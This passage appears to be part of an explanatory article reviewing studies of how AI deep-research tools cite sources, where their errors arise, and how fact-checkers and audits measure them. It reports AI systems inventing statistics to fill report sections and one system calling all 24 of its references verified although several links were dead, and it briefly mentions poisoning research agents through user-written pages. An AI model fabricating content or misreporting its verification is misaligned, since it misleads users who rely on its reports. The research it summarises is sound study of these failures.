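The newest models still overstate their sources. For *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Guy Zyskind of the University of Miami asked GPT-6 and Claude models about research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference. The models sometimes described an earlier paper as answering the question almost completely. Of 43 such descriptions, 34 were wrong, usually because the earlier paper differed in several important ways. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. The study covers ordinary answers and one kind of claim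 that models are especially prone to make, so it doesn't give an error rate for whole reports. It does show that a model can misdescribe a paper in an answer and recognise the mistake when checking is its only task.

### People misquote their sources too

Researchers have also audited citations in work written by people, and found errors there too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with the sources they cited. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

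In one serious error, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited never mention the syndrome. In a minor one, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article instead of the original research.

The cited source supports the claim for about 83% of statements in medical papers, compared with 79% of citations in ChatGPT's deep research and 50% in Gemini's. This comparison is rough because researchers usually judged the medical papers by hand, while a language model judged the tools' citations. The papers had also gone through peer review, which a consultant's report for a small town would not.

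The human error rate also depends on how researchers count. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4% across 28 studies. Some of those studies counted references rather than individual statements, although a paper often cites the same reference several times. When Jergas and Baethge later adjusted for this, the rate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0%.

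One older test judged citations by people and a machine by the same standard. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had their system write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts then graded 375 statements from these and the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. Among statements with a citation, the source supported 86.1% in the AI articles and 71.2% in Wikipedia. The team works mainly at FutureHouse, which developed the system, and the task was narrow and relied on scientific papers. Still, the result shows that a machine can cite more accurately than people when it has good sources and a limited subject.

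The defence is much weaker for invented sources. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, Columbia University researchers found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. That is about one in 24,000, although the rate rose twelvefold from 2023 through 2025. OpenAI's rate of dead web addresses is 3.5%, or one in 29, though a dead address isn't quite the same as a fake paper.

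### Why the audits disagree

Rao and colleagues cite scores of 78 to 94% for citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, but only 65% for the best system on citation quality in DRACO. The PwC figures for leading models are lower still. The officer's report illustrates how such differences can arise. Eight of its ten claims have links, and the linked pages support six of those eight.

Suppose one of the two failures is a page that won't open. An auditor who leaves out such pages finds that six of the seven remaining pages support their claims, or 86%. Another auditor counts the dead page as a failure but reads only the beginning of each page, and so misses two supporting figures that come further down. That auditor scores the same report at four out of eight, or 50%.

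The failure rate depends just as much on whether individual claims or whole responses are counted. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Kevin Wu and colleagues, in which sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search. The same researchers found that 50 to 90% of whole responses from seven models lacked full support. A long answer fails if it has even one bad citation, so the failure rate will nearly always look worse for whole reports than for individual claims.

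Judges also differ in strictness. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audited the medical summaries above Google's search results, and its automated judge found support for 47.1% of statements. Correcting for the judge's mistakes raised the estimate to 56.7%. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, when experts and an automated judge disagreed, 85% of the time the judge had accepted a claim that the expert did not think was fully supported.

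Comparing one team's 77% with another team's 79% therefore makes little sense. Comparisons within a single audit are safer because the same rules apply to every system, although a rule can still favor one way of citing over another.

The evidence on citation support favours people who won't rely on a report until someone has checked it. The PwC scores are probably too low, but many claims would still lack support after a correction. If half of GPT-5.4's failures came from the cut-off, the pairing rule and the uncertain verdicts, its support would rise from 48% to 74%, leaving about a quarter of its cited claims unsupported. DeepTRACE, which tested real products and left out unreachable pages, found that between a fifth and a half of the citations from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini failed to support their claims.

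The enthusiasts have a case for the best product, ChatGPT, because its 79% is close enough to the 83% for medical papers that the difference could come from how the citations were counted. Even at 79%, about eight of a report's 40 citations would not support the claims beside them.

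## Where errors enter and whether they can be fixed

A claim may pass through several language models on its way from a web page to the finished report. If weak models cause most of the unsupported claims, the next release may remove many of them. If most of these claims arise when one agent passes notes to the next, better models will help less, and developers will have to change how the tools work. Researchers who have examined how the tools work internally have found evidence for both explanations.

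Having one agent do everything would avoid the handovers, but in the mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a single agent fails more often as its context window fills up. In the same model, splitting the work gives each agent a fresh context, but an agent that works from a summary may fail because of what the summary left out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents passed on rules they had worked out for themselves, and performance suffered with all six models. That task is quite different from writing a report, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to weak models.

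### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Eran Hirsch of Bar-Ilan University and colleagues traced errors through the three open-source systems that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In each system, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and a lead agent writes the final report. The team ran 20 questions and, for each one, sampled up to ten sentences per agent. An automated judge compared each sentence with the material the agent received, not the original web page, so errors already in that material were not counted against the agent.

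The team traced errors in the finished report backwards:

1. Look for passages in the lead agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the lead agent invented something.
2. Check whether those passages had citations. If not, the lead agent relied on unsourced material.
3. Check whether the sentence kept the citations it needed. The lead agent may have dropped some or all of them.
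4. If the sentence passes, go to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeat the checks, until an error turns up or the trail reaches a web page.

| System | Agent | Model | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Report errors traced to this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Lead agent | GPT-5.2 | 31% | 85% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 71% | 15% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summary of several pages) | Tavily search service | 62% | Under 1% |
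| AI-Q | Searcher (extract from one page) | Tavily search service | 4% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Lead agent | GPT-5 | 17% | 53% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (writes the draft) | GPT-5 mini | 62% | 47% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 47% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summary of one page) | GPT-5 nano | 1% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Lead agent | gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 0% |
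| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summary of one page) | gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 0% |

Agents make more errors when they combine several sources than when they summarise a single page. Even GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, made a mistake in only 1% of sentences when summarising single pages. TrajectoryKit shows the increase most clearly because it uses the same small model throughout. The share of sentences with mistakes rises from 15% in its page summaries to 50% in the researchers' notes and 93% in the report.

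The choice of model matters too. AI-Q and MS-Agent, whose lead agents ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, made far fewer mistakes than TrajectoryKit, whose lead agent ran on gpt-oss-20b. The kinds of mistakes also differed. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and about 11% in MS-Agent's were inventions, and most of the rest were citation faults. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it. The team didn't run one system with several models, so it can't say how much of the difference comes from the model.

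The lead agent's 85% share of errors in AI-Q is probably too high, because the trace begins with the lead agent and stops at the first error. If a researcher invents a figure and the lead agent then drops the citation, the trace attributes the error only to the lead agent. The automated judge matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 sentences.

The lost Berkshire citation is one of the milder errors, because the statement was sound and the reader only lost the means to check it.

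A worse error began in a search service's summary of articles about a new US Space Force office. According to the summary, the office would put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases, but none of the articles mentioned this. A research agent accurately repeated the claim from the summary and linked to the articles, and the lead agent accurately passed that version on to the reader. In another case, the lead agent condensed a made-up software procedure into a vaguer sentence, which made the invention harder to spot.

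### Errors in planning, searching and summarising

Commercial tools show less of how they work, so *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the steps of five of them from what their websites showed. It also included an open-source system from Salesforce, and checked each planned action and each claim separately.

Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. The team chose 75 because two other research agents had made many errors on them, and created the other 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question so that it no longer had an answer. Error rates on everyday questions are probably lower than these:

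| Tool | Invented claims | Claims citing the wrong source | User's conditions ignored | Steps based on an earlier error | Impossible questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11% | 11% | 19% | 1.1% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 10% | 12% | 18% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11% | 11% | 11% | 1.8% | 72% |
| Grok | 15% | 13% | Not visible | Not visible | 8% |
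| Salesforce | 11% | 21% | 28% | 0.9% | 80% |

In planning, the tools overlooked a condition, such as "full-time" in a job search, more often than they did something unrelated to the question, which was rare. They could overlook "in frost" in the transport officer's question in the same way.

Few planned steps built on an earlier error, although Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect". In both Gemini and OpenAI's tool, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the process, which is close to what chance would produce. An error has to come before the one it causes, so if two linked errors fell at random points, the earlier one would land in the first third 56% of the time.

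There is more persuasive evidence that tools neglect some of what they find. They used much less of the material from later searches than from earlier ones. They also tended to neglect more of the important material in later stages, even when the search results improved, which suggests that the later pages did more than confirm what the tools already had. If a bus manufacturer's brochure turns up in the first search and an independent winter test in the sixtieth, the tool may leave the test out of its report.

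The tools also seemed more likely to use evidence they found repeatedly. The team grouped similar passages and looked at the quarter of the groups most relevant to each question. The tools used nothing from 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Part of that gap arises because a group counted as used if the tool used any passage in it, and large groups have more passages. Still, favoring repeated evidence would be a weakness on the web, where five news sites may copy the same press release.

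To see whether a better model would help, the team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system and ran 20 questions. The preference for early evidence barely changed, measuring 38.9% with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5 on the team's measure, and neither did the preference for repetition change much. This suggests that the way the system works is partly responsible. However, the team doesn't report how many errors the system made with each model, so it may have made far fewer with GPT-5, even if they followed the same pattern.

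Which stage causes the most failures also depends on the question. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), searching in the wrong direction accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, where the facts are hard to find, but only about 6% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tested nine leading models on questions that required combining evidence from many sources. Only 12 to 14% of the errors came from failing to find material, while more than 70% came from working out the answer incorrectly or misjudging how certain it was. More searching would do little to fix these errors, and in the PwC tests citation support fell as the models searched more.

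### Inventing content to fill a gap

The AI team at the phone maker Oppo studied about 1,000 reports for *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). Their benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items. Their classification of failures, DEFT, has 14 types. Five language models and human experts worked out these types from the reports and the records of how the systems produced them.

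Invented content was the most common type of failure, at 19% of the total. Not gathering enough information came next at 16%, followed by shallow analysis, ignoring the requested content or format, and misunderstanding the request, at about 11% each. Failure to cross-check important facts made up 9%. These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all claims or reports, and they combine results from commercial tools and much weaker open-source systems.

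The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a system that reported an annual return of exactly 30.2% over 20 years for an investment fund, although no such figure is public. Another system listed 24 references and described them all as verified, although several links were dead. When a system couldn't access a database it had planned to analyse, it might fill the section with invented material.

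Oppo's team calls this "strategic content fabrication", but we can't tell from a report whether a model had a strategy. A simpler explanation is that the system has a section to fill and nothing to put in it. Two findings fit this explanation. In Oppo's data, invention and poor information gathering tended to occur together, and in DeepHalluBench, Gemini recognised none of the 25 impossible questions and Grok only two. But training a tool to refuse more often isn't enough. Qwen and Salesforce's system recognised most of the impossible questions, but got none of the answerable questions of the same kind right.

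*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) gave 100 report-writing tasks to two open systems and found that they failed in nearly opposite ways. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, invented content in 80 of its reports and drifted away from the user's request in 7. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, invented content in 25 and drifted in 51. Overall, fewer reports overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on some sources (23 from Step-DeepResearch and 10 from Open Deep Research). GPT-5 judged the reports and may have been lenient towards those it had written.

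Those two systems differ in both model and design, but Yu and colleagues also ran a test on short search questions where they changed only the model. On one set of 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave up too early 75 times, while MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for research, did so only once. Changing the model alone can therefore change how a system fails, so developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another.

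### What happens when a user asks for changes

A user who spots a gap in a report can ask the tool to fill it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with five tools, including Perplexity's and OpenAI's with o4-mini. To simulate a reviewer, a language model found a rubric point that the report had missed and wrote a request for it, such as adding a part on how small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones. In a second test, the requests concerned only the format, such as adding a glossary or putting key terms in bold. In a third, the tool received only an instruction to reflect on its report and revise it.

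The tools added the missing point more than 90% of the time, but they damaged other parts of the report. When asked for new content, they covered 31% of the report's existing points less well or dropped them. When asked for format changes, which should have left the content alone, they still damaged 21% of them. For example, when the simulated user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the company Palantir, the tool dropped a whole paragraph. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the damaged points by hand and nearly always agreed with the automated judge, so inconsistent scoring doesn't explain the losses.

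Citations suffered as well. When Perplexity's tool received the instruction to reflect, 68% of its revised reports had no citations at all.

Further rounds didn't solve the problem. Perplexity's tool made 90% of the requested additions in the first round, but after the third its report contained only 66% of all the additions requested so far. Requests that listed several missing points at once did less damage than requests for a single point, so the transport officer would do better to collect all the changes in one message and keep the old version in case the figures on frost are missing from the new one.

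Telling a tool about gaps in its research strategy can also improve its report. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and Storkey, 2026), one round of this advice raised scores by about 8 to 15 points. Tools that reviewed their own reports without advice lost about as much as they gained. In later rounds with advice, tools lost up to 24% of what they had previously got right. The researchers based the advice on the scoring rubric, so it was probably better than a user could give without the rubric.

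### Which errors the repairs have reduced

Simple rules can deal with invented links. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes a checking agent that requires every link in a report to match a page the system actually opened. This should prevent made-up addresses, and the link-checking program that Rao and colleagues tested removed nearly all dead links. But neither method checks whether the page supports the claim.

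Built-in checks haven't eliminated citation errors. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial reports, 10 to 20% of claims had citations that didn't verify them, although many of the tools had their own checks. One report stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* and Chen and colleagues report more ambitious repairs:

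| Repair | Measure | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: give the lead agent page extracts instead of researchers' notes | Sentences supported by their citations | 64.5% | 69.7% |
| AI-Q: tell the lead agent not to use uncited information | Sentences supported by their citations | 64.5% | 69.6% |
| OpenAI (o4-mini): turn a content request into a step-by-step edit plan | Earlier points damaged | 29.6% | 16.1% |
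| OpenAI (o4-mini): give the revision to a separate model | Earlier points damaged | 29.6% | 10.7% |
| OpenAI (o4-mini): give the revision to a separate model | Cited claims supported after revision | 52.4% | 44.2% |

Using the page extracts removed one of the handovers, and the improvement suggests that the researchers' notes had caused some of the errors. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because each AI-Q figure has a standard error of three to four points. Even with the fix, about 30% of the sentences that needed support lacked it.

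The instruction to avoid uncited information had a narrower effect. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the lead agent's errors, but all citation faults together fell only from 70% to 60%, because other kinds, such as incomplete citations, rose as a share.

Having a separate model make the revisions protected the content but made the citations worse. Before revision, the cited pages supported about 75% of the cited claims in OpenAI's reports. That share fell to 52% after an ordinary revision and to 44% when the separate model made the revision.

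A separate model may be more useful for checking than for rewriting. In Zyskind's study, models caught most of the wrong descriptions of papers when checking was their only task. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) applies this idea to whole reports, using a second agent to check and correct each claim. That agent uses the same model as the first and has access to the same misleading pages, so it may repeat the first agent's mistake.

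Better models seem to invent less, since systems running on GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 invented less than those running on smaller models. But newer models don't reliably cite better. Some Claude and GPT models cited worse than their predecessors in the PwC tests. OpenAI's stronger o3 model still damaged 19% of earlier points when revising after content requests, though the trial covered only ten questions. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in the tracing and revision tests and may do better.

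Of these errors, neglected evidence has the least support for the idea that it can be fixed. Zhan and colleagues tried only one fix, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the pattern of neglect stayed almost the same. Users are also unlikely to ask for the missing winter test, because the report doesn't show that the tool found it.

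## Whether the claims are true and the evidence fairly chosen

A citation audit checks a claim only against the cited page, so it can't catch a mistake on the page itself. To find out whether the claim is true, someone has to look at other evidence. Even a report whose claims are all true can mislead readers if the tool read only one side of the evidence.

### Checking claims against the whole web

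Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, describe a checker that ignores a report's citations and looks for its own evidence. It runs on GPT-5 mini and works in four steps:

1. Split the report into parts short enough to handle one at a time.
2. Pick out the statements that contain something to verify, such as a number, date, event, place or person.
3. Search the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not it has a citation.
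4. Label the statement right if the evidence supports it, wrong if the evidence contradicts it, and unknown if there is too little evidence to decide.

The team gave each of nine tools 100 questions, mostly in August and early September 2025. The table shows averages per report. The second-to-last column gives the share of all statements that were right. The last column, recalculated from the team's counts, gives the share among only the statements the checker could decide.

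| Tool | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Right, of all | Right, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% | 96% |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro) | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen | 37.5 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72% | 89% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69% | 88% |
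| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 62% | 84% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 61% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% | 80% |

In the Qwen row, the three counts add up to slightly less than the total. The team dates the reports in the Claude row to August 2025, a month before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so they probably came from an earlier model.

Leaving out the unknown statements changes the ranking very little. OpenAI moves ahead of DeepSeek, and Claude ahead of Grok. But the scores change a lot. Perplexity's, for example, rises from 59% to 80%.

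Neither column gives the true share of accurate claims. The lower figure treats every unknown statement as false, though some may be true but obscure, or supported by evidence behind a paywall. The higher figure assumes that unknown statements are true as often as the others, which is probably too generous, because a checker often can't find anything on the web about an invented statistic. If the checker's other verdicts are right, between 76% and 94% of the statements in OpenAI's reports were true, and between 59% and 85% of those in Perplexity's.

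About 7% of DeepSeek's statements were wrong, compared with 5% of Gemini's and 6% of OpenAI's. Wang and colleagues credit DeepSeek with avoiding false claims because it had the fewest per report, but its reports were by far the shortest.

Gemini came second of nine here, although only about half of its citations supported its claims in DeepTRACE at around the same time. The questions and judges differed, but both results can be right if Gemini often wrote true sentences and attached the wrong links. Those errors would matter much more to a reader who has to show where a figure came from than to one who wants only the facts.

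To test the checker, four experts labelled 80 statements, and it agreed with them 73% of the time. An expert assisted by GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. Help from another language model may have biased that result. The comparison also merged "wrong" and "unknown" into a single label, so it doesn't show whether the checker can tell them apart. The last column of the table depends on that distinction.

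### Claims with no citation of their own

Searching the web to check every claim is expensive. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from LG AI Research, uses a cheaper method for sentences that have no citation. Suppose a report gives a bus's range with a citation, then adds, "This is enough for the town's longest route." The second sentence depends on the first, so the checker tests it against the first sentence's source.

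The method sorts claims into six types:

| Type | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Claim with its own citation | Checked against the cited page |
| Claim that relies on a citation earlier in the same section | Traced back and checked |
| Claim that relies on a citation in an earlier section | Traced back and checked |
| Recap of the report's own content | Not checked |
| Common knowledge or the writer's own result | Not checked |
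| Claim that needs a source but has none | Not checked |

DEER leaves the last type out of its "claim factuality" score, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims with a traceable citation. A made-up figure with no source anywhere in the report therefore can't lower that score. It lowers only a separate score for how many claims have evidence at all. Despite its name, DEER's factuality score measures citation support over a larger part of the report. The checker in DeepResearchEval would search the web for the made-up figure.

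Tracing claims to their citations is also difficult. In a test on 131 claims, about 71% of the citations the method traced matched those people chose. Taking every citation within five sentences of the claim did almost as well, at 68%.

### When a model doesn't know

Some wrong and unknown statements are probably guesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models answer from memory, without web search. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

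The firm also gives each model an overall score and lowers it for wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 67%, but it still answers wrongly or declines to answer on the other third of the questions.

A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question it can't answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%.

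These rates don't carry over to research reports, because a deep-research tool can look up facts its model lacks. They matter more when the search finds nothing, as with the impossible questions in DeepHalluBench, and the model must either guess or leave a gap.

### False claims with matching sources

A tool can also find a source that is wrong. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an evaluation method from Amazon Web Services, tested whether checkers detect this. The team wrote true and false versions of 15 claims and linked each version to a page that agreed with it. One false claim was that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles, a rule that modern oils have made obsolete. The team then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones.

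A citation checker from DeepResearch Bench gave a score of about 100% no matter how many claims were false, even when all of them were. DREAM's factuality score fell almost proportionally as the number of false claims rose.

DREAM takes two precautions that the description of DeepResearchEval doesn't mention. To check a claim that inflation has fallen to 2%, it searches for "current inflation rate", because a search for the claim itself would tend to turn up pages that repeat it. It then goes through the results twice, once for passages that support the claim and once for passages that contradict it. The score is:

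(supported + ½ × partly supported) ÷ (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

Claims that the checker can't verify are left out, as in the last column of the DeepResearchEval table.

The 15 pairs were an easy test. They included claims that the Earth is flat and the Moon landings were faked, which anyone can refute with a quick search. Errors in ordinary reports are rarely so well known. The true and false labels were also less clear in one pair. The false version attributed 46% of bitcoin transactions to illegal activity, while the true version attributed less than 1% of cryptocurrency volume to it. These figures measure different things, so one doesn't simply refute the other.

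On real reports, DREAM gave three open-source systems scores between 45 and 58 out of 100, much lower than the 80 to 96% in DeepResearchEval. Differences between the systems may explain some of the gap, but DREAM also checks only the 30 most important claims in a report, searches for contradictions and gives half marks for partial support. A score of 45 could mean that the evidence contradicted 55% of the claims and fully supported the other 45%, or that it contradicted about 10% and partly supported the rest.

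The choice of checker also makes a large difference. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a checker that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate on the paper's own benchmark than SAFE, an older fact-checking method, and 14.3 points more accurate than a research agent adapted for fact-checking. The benchmark gives a written reason for every label so that other researchers can challenge and correct the labels, which is sensible when experts and checkers disagree on a quarter of the statements.

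Some false claims were true when the source appeared. Ben Avraham and colleagues produced reports on 20 fast-changing subjects, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, using search results that were current or that stopped in January 2025 or January 2024. They scored each report against a list of current facts drawn up in December 2025. The average score was 79 for the current reports, 45 for those that stopped in January 2025 and 22 for those that stopped in January 2024. But DeepResearch Bench's score for comprehensiveness was 50 for both the current reports and the January 2025 ones. One of its criteria, for example, was whether a report gave the deadline for selling TikTok, and an old deadline could satisfy it.

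### Which pages the reports rely on

Researchers can also score the sources a report cites. DREAM has a language model rate each cited website from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 3 or less. Each site counts once per report, however often the report cites it.

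A site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a page on it is reliable. A bus manufacturer is a good source for the size of its own battery but a poor one for how its buses compare with a rival's. Anthropic's testers wanted their tool to use more personal blogs, which DREAM would probably mark down.

In DREAM's results, good sources didn't guarantee true claims. LangChain's open-source system, running on GPT-5, had the highest source score of the three systems, at 85 out of 100, but the lowest factuality score, at 45. The other two scored 18 and 3 for sources, largely because they rarely cited anything, so a low source score can mean either poor sources or missing citations. The source score can also depend heavily on which model judges it. On one set of questions, Smolagents' system scored 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 13 with Kimi K2.5 and 61 with DeepSeek V3.2.

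DEER has a simpler test of reliability, which separates journals, official statistics and recognised institutions from blogs, social media and forums. It also measures how evenly a report spreads its citations. The calculation starts with the sum of the squared shares, H. With N sources, the score is:

10 × (1 − (H − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N))

If a report cites one page nine times and another page once, H is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the score is 3.6 out of 10. If it cited each page five times, it would score 10. A report that cited five copies of the same press release once each would also score 10, because the formula counts pages rather than independent sources.

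In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026), research agents often relied on a small number of pages written by ordinary users when they answered questions about personal finance, medicine or which product to buy. Such pages can be the best evidence of how a camera holds up after three years, but they are weaker evidence about a drug. A handful of them can determine the answer even when the agent has run dozens of searches.

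Other language models also wrote some of the pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined the sources that AI search engines cited for questions on politics, health and the environment, and classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. A quarter of these came from 35 websites, and the rest were spread across many others. The study covered search engines rather than deep-research tools, and its estimate depends on how well the researchers could recognise AI-generated text. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, but if it repeats a mistake from elsewhere, a research tool may count it as a second source, and so may a fact-checker that searches the same web.

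### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose ten towns have published winter results for their electric buses. In four towns the buses ran well, and in six they failed to finish their routes. The tool happens to open the four good results first, treats them as enough and stops searching. Its report describes only those four towns. Every sentence is true, and every linked page supports the sentence that cites it, but the transport officer will still conclude that electric buses work in frost.

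A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with this report. A coverage score would reflect the missing towns only if the answer key included them. The one-sided answers that DeepTRACE found may arise partly in this way, though slanted questions also cause them.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how much the choice of documents can shift the evidence. They gave each research agent a fixed collection of documents and scored every document from −1 (entirely on one side of the question) to 1 (entirely on the other). On this scale, the ten towns in the example average −0.2 (four at 1 and six at −1), while the four that the tool read average 1.

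The team then changed only the order in which the search presented the documents, putting supporting evidence first in one run and opposing evidence first in the other. The difference between the two averages therefore shows the effect of the order.

| Test | Agent | Gap between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions from medical reviews, four rounds of search | Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B | 0.24 |
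| 36 debate topics, first two documents read | Open Deep Research, with Qwen2.5-32B | 0.58 |
| 36 debate topics, up to ten rounds | Several combinations of models and search methods | 0.96 |

A gap of 0.58 is large on a scale two points wide. If every document is clearly for or against, it is like moving from 50% supporting documents to 79%. In about half of the runs with Open Deep Research, the overall stance of the documents it had read (for, against or neutral) differed from that of the whole collection.

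The 0.24 gap may not be typical of medical questions, because the paper also reports a gap of about 0.04 on a separate set of 200 review questions.

Open Deep Research began both runs of each pair with the same search query. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, and the sequence of documents opened differed in 75%. The agent's early reading had changed its later searches, which is the danger the LongCat team warned about.

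In 4,800 runs on medical questions, the team also compared the documents the agents chose with documents chosen at random. For a given question, the agents' choices tended to shift the average in the same direction each time. Their decisions about when to stop had no consistent effect. This suggests that part of the bias is systematic, so rerunning the same agent wouldn't remove that part.

These experiments can't show how far a commercial report would go wrong. The models were small, and the team stacked the search results in a way an ordinary search engine wouldn't. Google's agent also runs about 80 searches, compared with two or four in these experiments. More searching may not be enough, since the gap was still large after up to ten rounds, but the search method in that test took account of which side each document was on. The scores also measure the documents an agent read, not the conclusion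 it wrote, and an agent could still notice and report that all its evidence came from one side. The average of a collection can't be taken as the true answer to the question, because it gives weak and strong studies the same weight.

Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what the whole collection supports from the part the agent read. The correction cut the gap from 0.58 to 0.07 for Open Deep Research, but it requires a complete list of the available documents and the probability that the agent would choose each one. Nobody has such a list for the open web, so the transport officer can't apply the correction to a finished report.

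### Ten reports from one prompt

The same question may produce a different report each time if the result depends on which pages a tool happens to open. Pykälä and Kaski (2026) tested this at Aalto University in Finland in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. On 27 April 2026, they sent Google's deep-research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times, then compared the links each report cited and the names it contained, such as those of companies, countries, hacker groups and software.

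They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two reports share by the number of different items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose one report on electric buses names Oslo, Helsinki, Tampere and Umeå, and another names Oslo, Helsinki, Bergen and Montreal. They share two of the six towns named, so the index is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, even though half of each report's towns also appear in the other. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

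Across the 45 pairs that ten reports make, the median overlap was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for links. A typical report had 162 different names and 79 different links, so two typical reports would share about 35 names and one or two links. The overlap was even smaller when Pykälä and Kaski looked for the same name with the same link beside it. The median pair shared four such combinations out of 678.

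Agreement was highest for countries and hacker groups, which have a limited number of well-known names. It was close to zero for security products, software and techniques. For most kinds of name, the tenth report still added new names at about the same rate as the earlier reports.

The test covered one system and one prompt, and a broad question allows far more variation than a narrow one. Ten reports on whether a particular bus can run for 200 kilometres at minus ten degrees might agree much better. The link count is also strict, because two addresses for the same article count as different sources, and two different articles can support the same fact. A language model extracted the names, and the researchers didn't fully check its work. Above all, the test didn't check whether the reports' claims were true or compare their conclusions, and two reports can reach the same sound conclusion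 from different pages.

The near-absence of shared links seems to conflict with the finding that agents often rely on the same few user-written pages. The subjects may explain the difference, since there may be only a few popular discussions of a given camera but there are thousands of pages on cybersecurity.

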